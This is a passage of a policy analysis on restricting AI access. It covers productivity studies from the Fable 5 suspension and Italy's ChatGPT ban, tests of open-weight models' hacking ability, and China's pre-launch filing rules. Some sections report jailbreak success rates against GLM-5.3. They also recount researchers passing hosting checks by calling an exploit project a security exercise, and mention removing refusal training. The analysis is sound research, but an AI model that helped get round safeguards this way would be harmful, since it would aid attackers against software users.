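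The argument weakens the longer crude filters stay in place. Anthropic took two months to narrow its biology classifier, and professional biologists waited longer than that for a way to apply for full access. The argument also doesn't justify blocking help that attackers can easily get from weaker models, and the classifier added in June probably blocked such help. It is even weaker as a defense of unexplained rejections, because a company could give reasons and review disputed cases without delaying a launch.

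## Developers who lost access: Fable 5 in 2026 and ChatGPT in Italy in 2023

What users lose when access to a model is restricted is hard to measure, because nobody can see what they would have done with it. A sudden ban makes this easier. Everyone affected loses the model on the same day, so researchers can compare their work before and after. Programmers are the easiest users to study, since many of them work in public on GitHub, a website that records who changed a project's code and when.

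### How a ban helps researchers measure the value of access

Comparing people who use a new model with people who don't can be misleading. Early users may be more skilled, which makes the model look better than it is. They may also save it for their hardest tasks, which makes it look worse. Studying a ban avoids much of this problem because the users did not choose when to stop.

Other things can change during a ban too, such as the number of public holidays. Researchers therefore also follow a group that the ban did not affect, and subtract that group's change. This is called a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers who lost a model finished 92% of their tasks before the ban and 88% during it, while other developers went from 90% to 89% over the same weeks. The estimated effect of the ban, in percentage points, is

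(88 − 92) − (89 − 90) = −3

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the weeks before the ban.

### What happened to Fable 5 users' code

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) applied this method to the nineteen days when US export controls kept Claude Fable 5 offline. Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everyone (*The Law of Stop*, 2026), so Hua had no unaffected country to use for comparison. Hua instead compared Fable 5 users with developers who used Claude Opus 4.8, the model most Fable 5 users switched to.

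The study follows pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone then merges (adds to the project) or rejects. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a change naming the model that helped write it. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban, and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 around that time but never Fable 5. Before Fable 5 came out, the two groups did similar amounts of work and had similar shares of it merged.

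| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Share of Fable 5 users' Claude-labelled pull requests that named Fable 5 | Share of all their pull requests merged within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May – 9 June | – | 92.7% |
| Available | 9–12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Suspended | 15–30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| Restored | 2–15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The share fell from 94.6% to 91.8% during the ban, but it fell further after Fable 5 came back, so the ban may not have caused the first drop. To separate the ban's effect from other changes, Hua compared each developer's work during the suspension with their own work before and after it, then subtracted the changes in the Opus 4.8 group on the same days. The main estimate is the average of two gaps, between the first Fable 5 phase and the suspension and between the restored phase and the suspension.

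By this estimate, the share merged within 7 days was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from −1.4 to +4.3. The study therefore found no clear benefit but does not rule out a modest one. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

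The developers also each opened about as many pull requests a day during the suspension (5.0) as before the release (4.8). Hua had no reliable comparison group for this number, so it is weaker evidence than the merge rate.

During the suspension, 74.6% of the group's labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8. The move back to Fable 5 was much smaller. Until 7 July, Anthropic let subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and it had released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June. Fable 5 also returned with a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often. These changes may have limited the move back, so it isn't clear evidence that many people had found they didn't need Fable 5.

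The 26.9% also understates Fable 5's share, because about a third of the group's labelled pull requests in July didn't name a model, mostly due to one developer's custom template. Among those that did, Fable 5's share was about 41%.

### What the merge rate can miss

Developers merged nearly all their code before the ban, so a better model could not have raised the merge rate much. During the suspension, about 8% of the group's pull requests were still unmerged after a week. If the true effect was 4.3 percentage points, the top of Hua's range, developers with Fable 5 would have merged about half of those within the week. A small change in the overall merge rate could therefore reflect a large benefit on the hardest work.

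Merging is also weak evidence of quality when nobody else checks the code, because a developer might accept clumsy code from Opus 4.8 as readily as good code from Fable 5. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who wrote the change merged it 95% of the time, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical change was merged in under half an hour.

Hua also looked for other signs of worse code. Developers later reversed 17 of 5,878 merged changes, about 0.3%, and the share was the same for both models. Reversals are too rare to show much about code quality, and developers can repair bad code without reversing it. Automated tests failed more often when Fable 5 was available, but that sample had no comparison group, and the failure rate varied widely between phases.

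Another weakness is that developers had Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, too little time to build their working habits around it. A company that had used the model for a year might have lost much more. If Fable 5's advantage was in long projects, few developers would have finished one by 12 June.

The sample is also narrow, since only 84 of the developers labelled any work with Claude's name during the suspension, and those labels covered about 7% of the group's pull requests. When Hua included all their pull requests, labelled or not, the estimated benefit of access was 0.5 points, with a range of −2.3 to +3.3. But only 14% of that work carried a Fable 5 label in June and 2% in July, so even a useful model would barely have changed the total.

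Weighting each developer in this larger sample equally, rather than counting prolific developers more, raised the estimate to 3.6 points. This was the only version of the comparison that showed a statistically significant benefit. With so many versions, one significant result could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the effect as zero.

None of these measures records how long the work took or how tired it left the developer. A developer could have kept up their usual output by spending an extra hour each evening correcting Opus 4.8's mistakes. The study also cannot show how many security flaws people failed to find or fix without Fable 5.

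Hua checked the result against five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, using 1,208 cases of developers switching. The share of changes merged within a week fell by 0.9 percentage points (range −1.9 to +0.2). This test has some of the same problems, because the developers chose when to switch and about 95% of their work was already getting merged, which left little room for improvement. The number of changes merged each week has no such limit. It rose by 2.4% compared with developers who did not switch, but the range was from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise, which includes gains large enough to matter to a company.

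Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI agents jobs that the older model can already do. A survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers supports this, since more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. If that is right, developers benefit from a stronger model only when they give it harder jobs, which is difficult to try during nineteen days of disruption.

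### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The best-known earlier ban was in Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The news came without warning, so developers had no time to prepare. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training.

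Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only software releases (finished versions that other people can download) by GitHub users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day, 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and code contributions did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users who listed no organisation.

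The two economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found no significant overall change in output, except that Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other problems).

Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users' output did not change overall, but they closed fewer issues. One possible reason is that less experienced users had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. The paper cites a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and people missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted less experienced users.

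In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They found that Italians' combined number of new projects, code changes and pull requests fell by 8.7% in the first week and by an average of 6.4% over the whole ban. Activity fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who were newest to GitHub, but did not change significantly among more experienced groups. Four weeks after access returned, the newest users' activity had still not fully recovered.

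| Study | GitHub users | Compared with | Period studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | More than 8,000 | Austria and France | Mainly two business days before and two after the ban began |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | More than 36,000 | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after |

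### Why the Italian estimates differ

The 50% fall was in releases, while the later study's 8.7% fall was in a total made up mostly of commits, small saved changes that happen far more often. A release may come at the end of weeks of work, and people can easily put it off for two days while they sort out their tools. Releases could therefore halve even if the amount of code people write changes only a little.

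The disagreement about beginners is harder to explain. The longer study's first week covers almost the same days as the shorter study, so the length of the ban cannot be the whole reason. The definitions also differ. One study's "less experienced" group is about half its sample, while the other's is the newest quarter. The 2024 paper mainly measures whether a user did anything on a given day, while the 2025 paper measures how much they did. A beginner who made two changes instead of ten would look unaffected on the first measure but badly affected on the second. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts and got broadly similar results, so the difference in measures is not a full explanation either.

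The 2025 estimate is the most useful of the three for judging the effect on the average developer because it uses more people and a much longer baseline, and adjusts for the number of working days. Easter fell during the ban, so comparing only a few days is risky. The 2025 estimate's margin of error runs from an average loss of about 2% to about 10%. The weekly results show significant falls in the first and fourth weeks but not in the second or third. It remains unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

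Bonabi and colleagues also looked at learning. During the ban, Italians started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in output. The drop was concentrated among users with moderate experience. Counting only finished code would miss this kind of harm, which might reduce people's output months later.

### Getting around the block

OpenAI enforced the Italian ban by location, so people could avoid it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Within days, Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy, as did use of Tor, a free network that hides where a user is. Both increases are for all internet users in Italy, and nobody knows how many developers regained access this way.

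People who kept using ChatGPT through a VPN lost little, so the average understates the loss to people who were cut off. If, for example, a quarter of developers kept full access, the 6.4% average would mean a loss of about 8.5% for the rest. But setting up a workaround also takes time. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally thought that this lost time, rather than the lack of ChatGPT, probably caused the two-day fall in releases, an explanation that would fit the quick recovery.

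Not everyone could use a VPN as a workaround. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that many companies' security rules prevent employees from installing one, while independent programmers have fewer restrictions. A ban by location can therefore fall hardest on people who follow their employer's rules. It would do less to stop a skilled attacker, who probably uses VPNs already.

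Fable 5 users could not regain access with a VPN because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere, so they used other models instead. A future order that Anthropic could enforce country by country would probably lead to more workarounds, as in Italy, and would be less effective at keeping the model from the people it targeted.

### Losing the best model or losing the tool

When Fable 5 users lost the best model, they still had one that was nearly as good in the same programming tool, whereas most Italians lost the only chatbot of its kind they had. This probably explains much of the gap between Hua's result and the losses in the 2025 Italian study, although the studies also use different measures.

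Sources disagree about what Italians could use instead of ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still available, but Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard didn't launch in Europe until July 2023 and Claude until May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, remained available. If developers had switched to it, their output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in others. Bonabi and colleagues treat these declines as similar. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction we would expect if some developers had switched.

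Hua's comparison is usually more relevant to decisions about pre-release review, because the break-even formula counts only the benefit users cannot get from the next-best model. If that benefit is as small as Hua's main estimate suggests, most programmers lose little from a short delay. The Italian evidence applies better to a country or company that depends on one supplier and loses all of that supplier's models at once.

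Losing AI altogether probably hurts developers more now than it did in 2023. ChatGPT was then a few months old, and programmers mostly copied answers from it, whereas agents now write and test code inside a project. When the research organisation METR tried to repeat an experiment that required developers to do some tasks without AI, more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without it, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put some people off.

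A developer's refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but not how much more they produce with it. METR's earlier experiment, using tools from the first half of 2025, found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower. The developers most reluctant to give up AI may also gain the most from it, so their absence would make the new experiment underestimate the benefit.

### Companies, scientists and security teams

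Bertomeu and colleagues found that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, the shares of Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could most affect did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms. The effect was larger for smaller and newer companies. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9% measures the difference between the two groups of firms, not a loss to the economy. The affected shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been worrying about future regulation as well as four weeks of lost work.

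The ban affected financial analysts too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, though the forecasts they did issue were not necessarily worse.

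The closest evidence for companies in 2026 comes from firms that were adopting AI rather than losing it. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' finished output rose by less. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. A firm that lost its agents for a few weeks might therefore lose less finished software than the fall in coding speed suggests, because reviewers could use the time to catch up. This review bottleneck does not explain Hua's result, since nearly all the developers in that sample approved their own work.

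Hua's data cannot show how much the suspension harmed scientists, or the security teams that lost Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's comparisons of its models on biology tasks do not measure research delays either. The harm to security teams would be easier to measure. Project Glasswing's members could publish how many flaws they found and fixed each week before, during and after the suspension, and compare those numbers with the records of similar organisations that never had the model.

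## Kimi K3: open weights that cannot be recalled

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its users lost the model within minutes. No company or government can do the same to Kimi K3, because anyone can download the model and keep it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. It published the weights on 27 July, as Sharma (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.

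K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so the model needs a group of data-centre chips to run. Many users therefore rent it from a hosting company, which could monitor for misuse. But an attacker with enough money can run K3 privately and avoid that monitoring.

### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the filters or withdraw the model, as UK AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

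Old copies keep working even after a safer version comes out, so if testers miss a danger before release, the only remedy left is to protect the likely victims.

### The joint British and American assessment

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They had no power over Moonshot, which published the weights on schedule.

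*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It records how far the model gets with each flaw, from causing a crash to full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second is the 32-step simulated network attack that UK AISI also used on Claude Mythos Preview. The table adds the leading American models' average ExploitBench score from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

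| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly behind the leaders, but it completed one attack, which shows that it could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, averaged in UK AISI's April results.

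The numbers have several weaknesses. The testers couldn't run their full set of tests because of how K3 was hosted, so its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had a deliberate way in and no defenders.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares K3 as anyone could use it with the closed models without their safeguards. K3 might have been more useful than a closed model to a criminal who could not jailbreak one.

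### Stronger open models by December

On 14 August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users.

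Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The identity checks on Z.ai's own service don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy. The two-week delay also gave defenders only a short head start. If they need 59 days to repair a flaw and attackers need one day to exploit it, as estimated earlier, users are still exposed for 44 days.

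In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, so it is much cheaper to run privately.

Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

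Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks that are better secured than the earlier one. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the first, a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's newest models had defeated.

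The difference between three successes and two is too small to be meaningful. The similar results matter because Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted users, while K3.1 Pro has open weights. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Faisal (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that, as in July, the American model ran with its safeguards off and the Chinese model ran as its developer had released it. Nobody was defending these networks either, so the results do not show that K3.1 Pro could defeat an alert security team.

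### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting a closed model can keep its abilities from attackers for at most roughly as long as an open model takes to match it. In 2026, researchers made several estimates of this delay for hacking abilities.

| Open-weight model | What it matched | Tester | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), on short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 months |
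| GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on simulated networks | UK AISI | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short hacking tasks | UK AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | The best closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Claude Mythos 5 (June), on simulated networks | UK AISI | 4 months to launch, 5 to published weights |

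The American testers at CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. They found a longer gap in overall ability, where GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The hacking gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so it has probably narrowed.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure the gap. Epoch AI's estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). Epoch AI's October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), describes the same gap as the age of the closed models that today's best open model matches. Measured this way, the gap grows every month until someone releases a better open model. If Epoch AI counted back from October, GLM-5.3 was only about four or five months behind when it came out in August, which fits the other estimates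 better.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects when it was made. If most new models pass an old test, an open model that also passes can appear to have caught up when it has not.

A fair estimate is that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers in September 2026, so an open model of similar ability could appear between January and April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

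The gap may depend partly on the restrictions themselves. In November, the chairs of two House committees concluded that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. If they are right, withholding a model also keeps developers from training on its answers, so an open equivalent would take longer to arrive. Offering the model widely as a hosted service would then bring that equivalent sooner, even with good safeguards against hacking.

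### What defenders can do in four months

Restricting a closed model can be worthwhile even if attackers will have an equally good free model within months, provided defenders use that time. UK AISI calls this gap "preparation time", and Fasano and colleagues credit the restriction of Mythos Preview with giving defenders a useful head start. People who think review is futile argue that such a short delay achieves little.

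Four months is about twice the 59 days that a repair might take, but volunteer maintainers often need longer because they have a backlog of reports. Paying more people to check and repair code would make any delay more useful, and it would keep helping after the delay ended.

Developers can provide much of this benefit without holding a model back from the public. Once a developer releases a hosted model with strong safeguards, defenders can use it while most attackers are still waiting for an open equivalent. A 30-day hold before release mainly adds protection against attackers who would have got past the safeguards, so it helps more when the safeguards are weaker.

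Security fixes can help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla sends it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours to attack the current version of the browser. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

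Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials, and the attacks relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. The experiment shows that defenders have to deliver fixes faster once an open model can read them. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to install.

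### Does restriction drive users to Chinese models?

A second objection is that restricting American models is self-defeating because customers will switch to foreign ones. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and advertised it as available across borders (CAISI dates the release three days later). The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers whose open models were almost as capable and much cheaper. The think tank CEPA expects European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar prediction about whole countries.

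The argument is plausible, since an open model protects its users against what happened to Fable 5's customers. But the critics are mostly making predictions, and none of them measured how many customers switched. Z.ai's timing is weak evidence, because a company cannot train a frontier model that quickly in response to an order, though it does show that a rival was ready to take advantage.

The objection is also much stronger against a sudden shutdown than against testing before release. Customers who lose a working product have reason to distrust the supplier, but few businesses would rebuild their software because an upgrade arrived a month late, since they would still have the current model. Predictable rules would further reduce the risk of customers switching. But if every American launch involved a long and uncertain wait, open models might gain customers steadily even without a shutdown.

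Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but cannot determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere can build on published weights. A few months may be enough if the policy is meant to let hospitals and software companies repair their systems, but not if it is meant to keep China from ever gaining a capability.

### American companies that already use Chinese models

The best evidence on why customers choose Chinese models comes from a congressional investigation that began in April 2026, two months before the shutdown. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results on 20 November. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. They also found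 that no American open-weight model competes on price and performance.

The investigation's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that an assistant built on these models handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. It also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

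These findings weaken the claim that American restrictions drive customers away, because price and performance were already attracting them to other models. They also suggest that offering such companies a good, cheap American open-weight model would be a better remedy than dropping review. The chairs' first recommendation is to build one.

The chairs compare Chinese models to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American phone companies. They warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can run downloaded weights on its own servers without sending any data to China, and replacing a model is usually easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers. But the chairs also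 warn that a model may behave in ways ordinary tests do not detect. That risk remains wherever the model runs, and it is a good reason to keep such models out of a power company's control systems.

Sharma is more concerned about dependence. A Chinese company can give away the weights and earn money from the cloud services and tools around them. Users would keep the models they had downloaded but would still depend on the company for better ones.

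American officials have considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, according to Axios. In 2025 they looked at letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. They also considered trade restrictions on the developers. Such rules would bind businesses that obey the law and deprive honest users of cheap tools, but they would do little to stop a hacker who already has the files.

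### China may also restrict its models

Access to new Chinese weights depends on the Chinese government's consent. In July the Financial Times reported that regulators led by the commerce ministry were discussing tighter export controls with large technology companies. According to Sinica Podcast, the talks covered sending model weights abroad. Moonshot still published K3's weights that month and K3.1 Pro's in November, so any new limits had not stopped the leading releases.

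Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) predicts that China will gradually restrict its models from about late 2028, such as by releasing them later abroad or limiting access to the strongest ones. It predicts that China will share less once foreign users depend on its technology and a few companies dominate at home. If so, restrictions on closed American models would last longer, and countries that rely on free Chinese models would need to have saved good copies.

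### Whether open release is responsible

An open model has large benefits that a hosted one cannot fully match. A hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. No supplier or government can change or withdraw the model. Researchers can examine its weights directly, which some of UK AISI's own safety research requires.

Open models are also cheaper to use, for attackers as well as everyone else. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, it paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another, the cost per task was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

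Whether these benefits justify a release depends on how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have. Some people think it adds little, and in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Saxe argues the opposite in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. On that view, a weaker open model can do more harm than a stronger hosted one, because criminals can run it with nobody monitoring them and use it to manage teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in.

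Saxe's point about monitoring is important, although a test score cannot show how many criminals will make the effort. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) counters that the companies that host models are often best placed to detect abuse. Their monitoring could help with the many users who rent an open model. But when Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, none of the hosts they used stopped them, including Z.ai itself. They had described the work as a security exercise, and an attacker could do the same.

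Publishing K3's weights was defensible on the evidence about hacking. K3 was only moderately better than GLM-5.2, which was already public, and it never achieved full code execution. The case for releasing GLM-5.3 after two weeks is weaker. The case for releasing K3.1 Pro is weaker still, because the release gave abilities like those of Mythos 5 to people Anthropic would have refused.

Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large total change. The best open model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24% in June to 32% in July and 54.4% in August. Each developer could say its model was just one step beyond what was already available, yet the best open score more than doubled in about two months. A developer should therefore also ask whether defenders have had time to prepare for the new level of capability.

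A more careful release would start with a hosted version and keep the weights private for several months. Independent testers would use a copy with its refusal training removed, since an attacker could have the same thing. Software maintainers would get early access. Users who need to run the model privately would have to wait, but the developer could still change its mind, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

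Such a delay would help less with biological weapons. Defenders can repair software in weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. The assessments by UK AISI and CAISI described here cover hacking, and UK AISI cautions against using its results to draw conclusions about other abilities. K3's modest score on ExploitBench is therefore no evidence that its weights were safe to publish as far as biological weapons are concerned.

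## Laws in force in China, the European Union and California

Moonshot did not need any foreign government's approval to publish Kimi K3's weights. But a company must pass an official check before offering a chatbot to the public inside China. Neither the European Union nor California requires government approval before a launch. European law requires developers to assess a powerful model's risks and lets the European Commission restrict the model later, while California mostly requires developers to publish information.

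### What China checks before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company only studies or uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most chatbots could, its provider must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

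In *Cybersecurity 2026*, the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" because the provider files its algorithm with the national regulator and its AI service with the provincial one. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a simpler local registration.

For the service filing, the provider submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A Chinese standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national version took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text includes these minimums:

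| What the provider tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 samples of training data, checked by hand | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% acceptable |
| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The question bank must cover 31 risks. Eight come under "core socialist values", a heading that includes subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions, while each of the others, such as breaches of copyright or privacy, needs only 20. None of the 31 covers a model's ability to break into a network or help someone make a pathogen.

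Officials also put questions to the models, and the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of these concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping.

The limit on unnecessary refusals is useful because it stops a company from passing by having its model refuse every question. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history.

### How long it takes and how many pass

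Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the city's average filing time had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city gives companies one-on-one guidance. The two-month average may not be typical, since Beijing has more filed models than anywhere else in China and was advertising its service to companies.

The number of filed services has risen quickly. Cui (2025) gives most of the earlier totals, CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) gives the March 2025 total, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for the end of 2025.

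| Date | Generative AI services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| July 2025 | More than 490 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| April 2026 | About 868 |

The last total adds the 48 services from January and February, reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the 72 in its notice for March and April. The regulator lists only services that passed, so its lists don't show how many companies failed, gave up or changed their product to pass.

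China extended its controls in 2026 without replacing the filing rule. The law firm Merits & Tree's AI bulletin for July 2026 reports that seven services that run on phones were filed and that new rules for humanlike AI came into force. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) explains that these rules require security management from a service's launch to its closure, and bar providers from passing users' conversations to third parties. In the first phase of a clean-up campaign, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 noncompliant AI products. This suggests that many products either avoid the filing system or break the rules after passing it. The government also said it was speeding up work on a general AI law.

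### Has review slowed China's AI industry?

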